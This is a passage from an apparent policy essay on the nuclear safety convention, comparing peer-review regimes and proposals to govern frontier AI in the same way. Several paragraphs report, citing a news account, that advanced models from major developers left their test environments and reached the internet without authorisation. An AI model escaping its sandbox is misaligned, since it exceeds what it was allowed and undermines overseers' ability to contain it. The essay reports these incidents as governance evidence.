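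The statement partly avoids this problem by also citing Article 1, which sets the aim of a high level of nuclear safety worldwide. Shelling the power lines that supply a plant plainly works against that aim, but a breach of a general aim is harder to establish than a breach of a specific duty. The treaty fits this situation badly because it was written to stop governments from neglecting their own reactors.

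The convention's rules would have prevented a ruling in any case. Article 29 provides only for consultation when states disagree, and because a finding required consensus, Russia could veto one against itself.

In 2023 the parties could not agree on who could represent Myanmar, where the army had taken power, so they postponed the decision and left its seat empty while they awaited guidance from the United Nations General Assembly. In principle they could also have relied on the Assembly over Zaporizhzhya, because it had already taken a position on Russia's annexation. But Russia attended the 2026 meeting and could object, whereas Myanmar had not attended in 2023.

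### What consensus preserved and what it left out

The parties had a similar argument over the 2023 summary report, which stated that one unnamed party could only partly fulfil its commitments because of the "ongoing armed conflict in the country". It mentioned neither Zaporizhzhya nor Russia's part in the conflict. Forty-one parties, including the United States, issued a joint statement regretting that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions (UK government, 2023). *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), the version released by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), adds that every country group had discussed what Russia's invasion meant for nuclear safety.

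The 2026 summary was a little more specific about the plant. It reported the loss of control of a nuclear installation due to armed conflict. A footnote identified theplant as ZNPP and noted that some parties had made "disagreeing statements" on the reporting about it. Those statements went into the separate President's Report. ASNR describes the discussions of the draft as lively and says opposing positions on Ukraine took up a large share of the time.

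In other respects the wording became weaker. The 2023 summary had a section on the situation in Ukraine and mentioned the challenge of protecting nuclear plants from armed attack. The corresponding section in 2026 referred to armed conflicts in general and the challenge of maintaining safety during them. The word "Ukraine" now appears only in the summary's list of participants.

One view is that this vagueness was worth accepting to keep the review going. Russia had to agree to the summary, so if the text had blamed Russia, there would probably have been no summary. The 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document after Russia objected to a draft that mentioned Ukrainian control of the Zaporizhzhya plant.

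Supporters of this view also have good reasons to want Russia to take part. It operates a large fleet of reactors and is building the first plants in Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye. Ukraine still had other plants to report on, and it sent 276 questions to other parties despite the war. If either country had left the process, the review would have lost information about dozens of reactors that are not in dispute.

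The opposing view is that consensus let a state that had endangered a nuclear plant help decide how the official record described what happened. In 2026 Russia gave one of the three presentations at a session on strengthening national regulators, while the Ukrainian regulator could not enter its country's largest plant. Readers who rely on the summary will not learn which country took control of the plant. On this view, if states cannot name such an obvious danger in the review, they are unlikely to be frank about less obvious ones.

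The public could still read the accusation despite the need for consensus, because governments published their statements themselves. The EU states even welcomed the 2026 summary's mention of the situation. Fewer parties joined the EU statement than had signed the joint one in 2023, and the United States and Hungary were among those missing. Their absence does not prove that their views had changed, since the UK was also missing and made a stronger statement of its own.

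The case for consensus is convincing for the review as a whole, because Russia and Ukraine both took part in 2026 and the work on other reactors continued. It is much weaker for Zaporizhzhya. The meeting did not settle who should report on the plant, it did not restore the Ukrainian regulator's access, and it had no means to secure the power lines. Outsiders learn about conditions there most directly from IAEA experts stationed at the site under arrangements separate from the Convention's review.

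## What on-site review and European law add

IAEA experts at Zaporizhzhya can walk through the plant, whereas delegates at a review meeting see only documents and a presentation. In peacetime, several other reviews send people to plants or regulators, and some have stronger ways to get problems fixed. On request, the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines national regulators, and its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines plants. Nuclear operators review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). EU law makes some reviews compulsory.

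| Review | What triggers it | Who reviews | What they examine | What the public sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | The treaty, normally every three years | Other parties' delegates | Reports, written answers, a presentation | Most national reports, but not the country reviews | A progress report at the next meeting |
| IRRS | A government's request | Foreign regulators and IAEA staff | The regulator's rules, staff and inspections | The mission report, if the host agrees | A return visit, by invitation |
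| OSART | A government's request, for one plant | Foreign plant experts and IAEA staff | The plant at work | The report after 90 days, unless the host country objects | A return visit after about 18 months |
| INPO | Membership, about every two years | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | The plant at work | Nothing about individual plants | Pressure from other chief executives |
| WANO | Membership, about every four years | Mostly engineers from other countries' plants | The plant at work | Nothing about individual plants | A follow-up review |
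| EU topical review | EU law, at least every six years | Regulators from other countries | National reports on one subject | The national reports and the findings | A national action plan |

### IAEA missions to plants

The IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes how a mission works. A government requests a mission 18 to 24 months ahead, and the plant, its owner or the regulator agrees to finance it. About a year before the visit, the IAEA and the plant choose the subjects the team will cover. The plant then assesses itself and sends the team a file on its organisation and performance.

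In an OSART review, ten to thirteen outside experts and two or three IAEA staff spend three weeks at the plant. They read documents and interview staff, but generally spend more than half of the review watching people work. They can therefore see a technician skip a step in a maintenance procedure that a delegate in Vienna might only know exists. Plant staff check the reviewers' facts, and the team compares its observations with IAEA safety standards. It makes a recommendation where the plant should improve and a suggestion where it could do better still.

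The standard subjects of an OSART review concern how people run the plant, such as training, maintenance and emergency preparedness. They do not include estimates of tsunami height at the site. The IAEA reviews site hazards separately, also on request. An OSART team at Fukushima Daiichi could therefore have criticised the emergency drills without learning of TEPCO's tsunami estimate.

The IAEA had carried out 227 OSART missions and 167 follow-up visits by the time of its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). The missions are spread very unevenly. By May 2022 France had hosted 34, the United States nine and India one. According to ASNR, France's country group listed commitment to these missions among France's areas of good performance in 2026. Iran, which has never joined the Convention, hosted a mission in 2018. Voluntary missions can therefore reach countries outside the treaty, though Iran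 could keep the report from its neighbours across the Gulf.

Even the Fukushima accident may not have persuaded reluctant countries to request missions. In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed a plan that called on every member with nuclear power plants to host at least one mission within three years. In May 2013 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said that requests did "not appear to have increased" and that several countries had still never made one (Dalton, 2013, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*). The IAEA's brochure says the accident led to more frequent requests. Both could be right if the increase came after Amano spoke.

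OSART missions differ from the Convention's procedure mainly in having a return visit. About 18 months later, three to five people come back to interview staff, inspect the plant again and record what the operator has done about each finding, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*. An IAEA analysis of 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018 found that operators had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, more than 95 percent of the findings.

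That figure is encouraging but flattering, because it combines finished work with unfinished work, the agency was assessing its own service, and only operators that invited the team back are included. Those operators had asked for the advice, so they were probably keener than most to act on it. The IAEA also says that an OSART mission is not a regulatory inspection and does not try to judge a plant's overall safety. Still, a high rate shows that hosts act on the advice they receive, and outsiders cannot establish that much about the Convention's challenges and suggestions.

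### IAEA missions to regulators

An IRRS team examines the regulator and the laws it works under. The team for China's latest mission included 20 senior regulators from 17 countries, including Russia and the United States, and four IAEA staff (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA reviews China’s nuclear safety framework*). The team members know the work they are reviewing and can question the host's staff for days, whereas a country group spends less than half a day on each report.

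Between 2006 and 2016 the agency carried out more than 80 of these missions, including follow-ups, according to the IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide*. The agency recommends one every ten years. In 2024 it completed four full missions and three follow-ups, and it had more than 21 requests for the next two years. Some countries planning their first nuclear plant or research reactor wait until the last of the IAEA's three preparatory phases before inviting a team. By then the regulator's setup is harder to change, and the agency now encourages earlier visits.

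The share of recommendations closed varies a good deal. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that the follow-up team closed 19 of the 24 recommendations and ten of the 19 suggestions that the United Kingdom received in 2019. Belgium had closed eight of 17 recommendations and 14 of 15 suggestions three years after its 2023 mission, according to Energy Jobline (2026). Together, the two countries had closed about two-thirds of their recommendations.

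These rates can't be compared directly with the 95 percent for plants, which includes work in progress. Items can also be closed before the work is complete. In Spain, the follow-up team closed some "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework*.

There is probably still a real difference. A plant manager can rewrite a procedure without asking anyone, but a regulator often needs its government to change a law or find money. The British follow-up team found that some regulators could not recruit and keep enough specialists, and it recommended pay reform where necessary, which no regulator can carry out alone.

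The IAEA calls an IRRS mission an "adequate indicator" of how effective a country's oversight is. That claims too much, given that the 2007 mission to Japan found NISA effectively independent. Access to a regulator's offices doesn't help if the reviewers are too polite about what they find. Mission teams still identify weak independence in some countries, so not every team is lenient. Publication may discourage leniency, because outsiders can compare a team's judgement with later events. In *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026), the Nuclear Regulation Authority published the latest findings on Japan a week after receiving them.

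### Operators reviewing operators

American nuclear companies founded INPO in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, spend about two weeks at each plant and give it a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. INPO sends its report to the company but does not publish it.

The rating matters because, unlike most of the Convention's criticism, it reaches people who control budgets, in front of rivals whose opinion they care about. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies' plants from best to worst. Secrecy may even help here, since chief executives would probably resist a public ranking.

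The other executives have good reason to press a laggard to improve. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to the industry's realisation that an accident at one plant would hurt the owners of all the others. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed costly new requirements on plants across the country, and most of the companies that paid for them had done nothing wrong.

Insurance makes part of that shared interest financial. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best. If its losses are too large, it can charge each member an extra sum of up to ten times that member's annual premium. For the South Texas plant in the year from April 2014, NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) set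 a premium of $4.785 million and a maximum extra charge of $47.85 million. NEIL had never used this power, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, but every member has to show that it could pay.

Claims from the public are covered in a similar way. Owners buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site, and the total cover available has grown to more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After an accident, most of that would come from charges on reactor owners, including those with no connection to the plant. According to some accounts of INPO, a poor rating also raises a plant's premium. This is plausible, but the ratings are secret, so outsiders cannot measure the effect.

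Peer pressure still failed at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised it for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the management in an unusually harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Because the NRC had already closed the plant, the letter's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the shutdown.

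Rees presents INPO as a surprising success, and some figures support him. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But his book is a study of institutions and has no comparison group to isolate INPO's effect. All American plants came under INPO at about the same time, just as the NRC was tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

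A better test would compare plants that changed with plants that did not. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman made this comparison for American reactors, about half of which passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power companies. Safety at the reactors that were sold did not deteriorate relative to the others, and on some measures it improved. Her study measures the effect of ownership, not of peer review, which had no comparison group because every American plant was reviewed. INPO also missed serious problems. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the steel in one part of the reactor vessel's lid, despite years of INPO evaluations and NRC inspections.

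WANO tried to extend this system worldwide. Operators founded it in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, and companies from both sides of the Cold War joined. At first its reviews were voluntary and covered mainly operations. TEPCO's membership did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. After the accident, WANO set a four-year review cycle and added design and severe accidents to its reviews.

An accident at one WANO member's plant can also harm the others, as when Germany shut eight reactors in 2011 because of an accident in Japan. But WANO's members have no common insurer, and a chief executive in one country has little power over a state-owned company in another. INPO's results, whatever their true size, are therefore hard to reproduce abroad. They may be easier to reproduce inside a single industry, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and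 Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI companies from the nuclear industry's voluntary bodies.

### Compulsory review in European law

The argument over sovereignty also took place inside the EU. When Euratom joined the Convention, the European Commission and the member states disagreed over which of the Convention's duties fell within Euratom's powers. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2002 that those powers extended to the safety of nuclear plants, which strengthened the Commission's position. In 2003 the Commission proposed common nuclear safety rules and a role for itself in verifying compliance, but several member states blocked the plan.

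A weaker directive followed in 2009. Much of it repeats the Convention's duties, but the Commission can take a government to court for failing to comply, and the court can eventually fine it. The directive also requires each state to assess its framework and regulator at least every ten years and to invite an international peer review of them. European governments usually meet the peer review requirement by asking for an IRRS mission, so missions to EU members are less voluntary than the IAEA's description suggests.

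In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, heads of government called for "stress tests" of all EU plants, before any law required them. The tests examined what would happen if an earthquake, a flood or a long loss of power and cooling exceeded what the designers had assumed. Operators assessed their plants first, and national regulators checked the assessments. In early 2012, teams of experts from other countries and the Commission reviewed the results and visited every participating country and some of the plants. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

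The results were much more specific than anything the Convention's review publishes. In October 2012 the Commission reported that 54 of the 145 reactors examined fell short of current standards for calculating earthquake risk, and 62 fell short of those for flood risk. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. The Commission found no technical reason to close any plant but estimated that the necessary improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. Regulators then published national action plans and reviewed one another's progress in 2013 and 2015.

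Critics objected that the tests left out sabotage and included little about ageing equipment. No one can know, either, how many of the improvements governments would have ordered without the tests, since the accident had frightened them all. Even so, the European reviewers produced lists of missing equipment, while the Convention's parties responded to the same accident mainly by revising their guidelines and objectives.

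In 2014 the EU amended its directive and made part of this permanent. At least every six years, member states must choose a safety topic, publish national assessments of it, review one another's assessments and follow up on the findings. The amendment also contains the safety objective that Switzerland could not get into the Convention the following year. The objective applies in full to new plants, but for older ones it calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements. EU law is binding, but this wording leaves regulators much of the discretion they have under the Vienna Declaration.

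The first topical review, in 2017 and 2018, dealt with ageing. Sixteen EU countries took part, along with Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. They found no major deficiency in how power plants managed ageing, but saw room for improvement in areas such as inspecting buried pipes. They also found that research reactors managed ageing less systematically. Each country then wrote an action plan. The second review, on fire protection, ran through 2023 and 2024 and covered research reactors, fuel facilities and waste stores as well as power plants. It is too early to tell how much its action plans will change.

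These topical reviews resemble the "horizontal" groups that the Convention's parties considered before 1999, because every country answers the same questions on one subject. But like the Convention's peer review, the first topical review relied mainly on documents and a workshop. The law made peer review regular and public, but it did not give foreign experts a general right to inspect reactors.

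### The reactors that closed before or after accession

Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia together closed eight Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009, all of types that western European governments considered impossible to upgrade at reasonable cost. This is the clearest case of outside pressure changing a government's decision on old reactors, and it involved no peer review of this kind.

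| Plant | Reactors closed | Closing dates | Joined the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 4 | End of 2002 (two) and end of 2006 (two) | January 2007 |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 | May 2004 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 | May 2004 |

Article 6 of the Convention, on substandard plants, bound all three countries, and they presented reports at the first review meeting in April 1999. Later that year they committed to dates for closing plants, so a defender of the treaty could claim that it deserves some credit.

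The terms of EU accession explain the timing better. The three governments committed to the closures in the autumn of 1999, shortly before EU leaders decided in December to open membership negotiations with them. The closing dates then became part of the accession treaties, whereas the Convention sets none.

Lithuania's closure of the Ignalina plant shows how strong the obligation was. The plant supplied more than two-thirds of the country's electricity. In October 2008, almost nine in ten voters in a referendum chose to keep its remaining reactor running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government closed the reactor on schedule the next year.

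The EU also helped with money, committing about €3.8 billion by 2020 to decommissioning and related energy projects in the three countries. The 1994 negotiators would not write this kind of payment into the Convention. But money alone had not worked in Bulgaria. In 1993 the country accepted an international safety grant and agreed to close its four oldest reactors by the end of the decade, provided it had replacement power, yet it kept them running until EU membership was at stake.

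Countries that were not joining the EU provide a rough comparison. Armenia, a party to the Convention, still operates a reactor closely related to Kozloduy's oldest. It turned down an EU offer of about €100 million towards closing the reactor because it had few other ways to replace the electricity. Russia, also a party, still runs several reactors of the Chernobyl type. Both countries have upgraded their plants, but neither has closed all its reactors of these designs. Ukraine did shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, after the G7 countries and the EU promised financial help.

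The comparison is imperfect because countries that wanted to join the EU differed from Armenia and Russia in many other ways. A closure also does not show how much risk it removed. An IAEA team visited Kozloduy's third and fourth reactors in 2002 and judged that Bulgaria had dealt with many of their known weaknesses. The EU still insisted on closing them, and many Bulgarians thought it did so for political reasons, despite the engineering evidence. Membership was a strong incentive, but the EU applied it to a fixed list of reactor types and took little account of upgrades.

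### Which feature does the work

The value of on-site review and European law depends on what keeps a plant from being safer. If nobody has noticed a problem, access to the site matters most, but reviewers also need a standard to compare the plant with and a willingness to criticise it.

If everyone knows about the problem and the remedy is cheap, a return visit seems the most useful addition. It costs little and makes a manager show the reviewers what has changed. The Convention could borrow more from the practice of return visits without giving anyone the power to inspect. National reports already have to describe how a country has responded to international missions, according to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The parties could ask each country to list every open recommendation, with a date for completing it.

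Closing a working reactor is an expensive remedy, and no voluntary mission is known to have made an unwilling government do it. The promise of EU membership, together with money, achieved this in three countries. Law alone looks weaker because the directives now bind governments that are already members, and their "reasonably practicable" standard gives the Commission little to enforce if a regulator decides that an upgrade costs too much.

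Selection bias affects nearly all of this evidence. Governments choose when to invite the IAEA, and for OSART they also choose the plant, so the worst-run sites may be the least likely to receive a visit. Good safety data are also lacking. INPO and WANO keep their ratings secret, the rate at which hosts close recommendations measures compliance with advice rather than safety itself, and severe accidents are too rare to be a useful measure. A better study would track unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures at plants before and after an OSART mission, and compare the changes with those at similar plants that had not yet had one.

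On the present evidence, the limits that governments accepted in 1994 and again in 2015 had a real downside, mainly for the neighbours of old reactors whose owners could not or would not pay to upgrade them. The downside was smaller for cheaper improvements, because a willing government could still invite the IAEA to review its reactors.

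## The proposals to govern frontier AI in the same way, and the case against

Writers who want to model AI governance on nuclear governance rarely mention the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Most cite the IAEA, usually for its weapons inspections rather than its administrative role in the Convention's review. Similar inspections for AI would send foreign experts into data centres. Under a review like the Convention's, a government would instead receive written questions about its regulator.

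### What an "IAEA for AI" usually means

The idea of an IAEA for AI spread in 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, both supported it. Klyman and Piliero (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) note that Altman has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. The NRC can shut down a reactor, which the IAEA cannot. The Convention deals with the relationship between national regulators like the NRC, so it falls somewhere between Altman's two suggestions.

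Other papers mix safety and weapons control in a single model, although the compulsory nuclear inspections concern weapons and the safety standards are mostly voluntary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes nuclear governance as one system of international inspections and standard-setting. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, lists safety standards and emergency response among the functions that AI governance could borrow, but tests the model on Iran's nuclear programme and on chemical weapons in Syria and Russia.

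The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) mentions the Convention but groups it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it is unclear whether AI governance should borrow the Convention's reports or the NPT's inspections. The paper came from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) is closer in subject because it draws lessons from the IAEA's work on nuclear safety.

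*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the best picture of how common each use is among researchers. It reviews 43 works and sorts them into four areas: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. It cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model, including Cha's, and seven others that draw on the regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous industries, mostly for domestic rules. It does not mention the Convention.

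She included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear field, so her numbers do not measure how popular nuclear models are among AI proposals in general. Politicians seem to prefer an agency too. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* compares four kinds of institution and finds that international leaders suggest a global AI agency most often.

Proposals from the autumn of 2026 take a similar approach. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases (Robinson and Üzümcü 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). Few people explicitly advocate a treaty under which national AI regulators answer to one another, although several proposals include parts of one.

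### The case for national regulators under peer review

A treaty modelled on the Convention would require governments to give up very little, and earlier plans that required more have failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear fission and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to a RAND study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could say the same of an agency that froze AI development while American companies were ahead, and the United States would have reason not to hand over its most valuable industry.

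Under peer review, the United States would keep authority over OpenAI, and China over DeepSeek. Each would explain how it uses that authority and take questions from the other countries. In 1993 most governments with reactors told the GAO that they wanted roughly this arrangement and no international enforcer. Governments with frontier AI developers have similar interests, so they might want the same.

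The arrangement would also not require a new world agency for AI, because governments would supply the reviewers and an existing organisation could host the meetings.

Peer review could also begin before anyone agrees on detailed standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) shows how widely experts disagree on them. Most proposals would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that they cannot yet certify a system as safe. A Convention-style duty to take "appropriate steps" would let each government choose its own threshold and tests, and then defend its choices.

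OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed recent incidents in which advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian account of a *Foreign Affairs* article. Under an AI version of the Convention, the American report would have to explain whether a regulator knew about the tests, whether it could have stopped them, and what it ordered afterwards. Another government could ask whether companies that had reported no such incidents had looked for them. Governments could do all this without agreeing on how capable a model may safely become.

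The nuclear precedent only partly supports the argument about standards. When the Convention began, the IAEA had been publishing safety standards for decades, and engineers largely agreed on what a safe reactor needed. If an AI regulator told its foreign counterparts that its tests were appropriate, they would have much less to compare that claim with.

### The Convention's duties translated to AI

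The table below gives an AI equivalent for each of the Convention's main duties. The last column names someone who has proposed all or part of the equivalent. "Author's construction" marks an equivalent inferred from the treaty that none of the sources proposes. Among the sources, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes national regulation with an international agency above it.

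| Duty in the Convention | Equivalent for frontier AI | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (Article 7) | Government approval before a company trains or releases a frontier system | Belfield, as a later stage of regulation |
| Independent regulator (Article 8) | A national body that can halt training or release and is separate from the ministry that promotes AI | Scholefield and colleagues for the power to pause; author's construction for the separation |
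| Operator's prime responsibility (Article 9) | The developer remains responsible for its system's safety after a regulator has approved it | Author's construction, though Hatz reviews a proposal for nuclear-style liability |
| Safety assessment (Article 14) | A written safety case before training, independent tests before release, and a new assessment after major changes | Belfield for the first two; author's construction for the third |
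| Informing neighbours (Articles 16 and 17) | Fast warning of incidents to other governments, and enough information beforehand for them to prepare | Wasil for crisis channels; author's construction for information beforehand |
| Reporting and review (Articles 5 and 20 to 28) | Regular reports on how each government regulates its developers, with written questions and a meeting | Author's construction |

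Most of the Convention's domestic duties have a counterpart in published proposals for AI, which fits Hatz's finding that the literature on domestic regulation is fairly optimistic. The core of the Convention, the review of governments by other governments, has no such counterpart. Proposals for national AI regulation that include outside checks generally assign them to an agency.

The duty to inform neighbours fits AI least well. An AI system that attacks computer networks can reach any country with an internet connection, so the duty would have to cover all the parties. That would be a reason for wide membership, but governments would also have to decide how much to reveal about a system's weaknesses to countries they distrust.

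### Certifying national regimes

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stricter way to examine regulators in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulation met them, leaving individual companies and models to the national authorities. The paper's examples come from aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering, where international bodies already assess how well governments supervise their industries.

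Certification, unlike the Convention's review, can end in failure. States in the scheme could then ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from the uncertified country, and refuse to sell it specialised chips. Defenders can argue that these penalties correct the Convention's main weakness. In the earlier example of the two reactors, peer pressure failed because a government would lose 10 by upgrading, but a trade penalty worth more than 10 would change its decision.

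The plan keeps responsibility with national governments, so states would give up less sovereignty than they would to a world regulator. However, somebody has to decide what counts as passing, which makes the disagreement over thresholds and tests a practical problem. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, one of several that have been proposed.

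The penalty would also work unevenly. A small country that needs foreign chips would have a strong reason to comply. The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, would also be the hardest to exclude from trade. If either refused certification, enforcing the rule might hurt its trading partners more than it hurt the offender.

### Inspecting data centres

Belfield's plan also relies on certification but adds direct checks on computing facilities. Governments would first require companies to notify them of very large training runs, and later to submit risk assessments and obtain approval. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor the national rules. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. The agency would grow out of existing summits and safety institutes, and would test audits and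 inspections of data centres only at a late stage.

Belfield thinks such inspectors would have physical things to count, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from a few suppliers. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the internationally controlled dual-use nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. An auditor could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would not need to learn what it was computing.

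The plan assumes that progress in AI will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need. Hatz points out that controlling chips also does much less to stop a model from spreading once a developer releases its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would give outsiders more direct power. Auditors would examine any model above a compute threshold, along with the company's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable, a power the Convention gives nobody over a reactor.

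Some proposals would prohibit most frontier development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a moratorium that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The parties would meet at least once a year to revise the cap, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a given capability requires. By comparison, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety spent more than a year on the Swiss amendment alone.

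Supporters of these stricter treaties have good reason to distrust the Convention's approach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states but lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as exceptions. It argues that if a state outside the treaty built one artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, the danger would be as great as that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

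If that is right, reporting and learning would come too late. The nuclear industry improved after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima because people survived those accidents and could study them. Peer review would be more useful if AI failures start small and give some warning, as the escapes from test environments did. A government that expects a single irreversible failure would reasonably want inspectors and a power to stop work, even if fewer countries would sign a treaty that included them.

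Some of what inspectors do could be done for AI without a new treaty. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses in weapons verification and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She takes no position on an IAEA for AI. She judged a public database of news, company announcements, research papers and leaks highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rated wider voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. She gave a required inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low feasibility rating, because it would need a central body with the authority to demand it.

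Her database would help a peer review at least as much as it would help an inspectorate. A similar database might have led foreign delegates to the Japanese geologist's public warning about Fukushima, and hers would give AI reviewers material to compare with a government's own account. The IAEA's safeguards department already compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and with open sources.

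### Companies reviewing companies

Other proposals start with the developers. Simpson and colleagues point out that developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and that the US AI Safety Institute set up a wider consortium. They draw four lessons from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations to AI consortia and two to national regulators. They argue mainly that companies have expertise and resources that regulators lack, and that well-run voluntary schemes can reduce risk without overburdening firms.

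An AI version of INPO, the American nuclear operators' body, would send engineers from rival developers to examine each company's safety work and report privately to its chief executive. The engineers would probably understand a training run better than a diplomat or a newly hired regulator. They could also start without a treaty and visit as often as new models appear.

AI developers might come to fear, as INPO's members did, that one company's accident would bring costly rules for all of them. But they would be reviewing direct competitors, whereas most American utilities sold electricity in separate regions and had no secrets of comparable value. A reviewer could learn a competitor's best methods along with its mistakes, so companies would have good reason to limit what they show.

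INPO also worked alongside a government regulator that could close a plant, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. Simpson and colleagues address recommendations to national regulators, which suggests that they do not expect companies to manage without government regulators. Trager co-wrote both this paper and the certification plan, and the two proposals could operate together.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

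Some critics think all these proposals start from the wrong example. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, and a state that cannot obtain either material cannot build one. AI is mainly software with uses in every part of society, and anyone can copy an open model. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy similarly told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

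Those arguments are strong against copying the weapons inspectorate but weaker against copying the Convention, whose reviewers work from written reports. A government could describe how it licenses software just as it describes how it licenses reactors. However, if capable models spread to thousands of users, its regulator may control only a small part of the danger, and even an excellent report on that regulator would cover little of the rest.

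Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and that fear of one was distracting people from harms already under way. Part of this is now out of date, because developers have since reported systems that broke out of tests on their own, which was largely a theoretical worry at the time. According to Digi24, though, the *Foreign Affairs* article finds that these incidents have caused no large-scale damage and are too remote from daily life to sustain political pressure for oversight. Chernobyl created that pressure for the Convention, and governments may be unwilling to accept even modest duties for AI until something similar happens.

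*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific rules. A hospital and an air force use AI in different ways, and each already has specialised regulators. This is a good objection to giving one body responsibility for AI in general. It applies less to a treaty limited to the few companies that train frontier systems, since a model that can help someone attack computer networks doesn't belong to a single sector.

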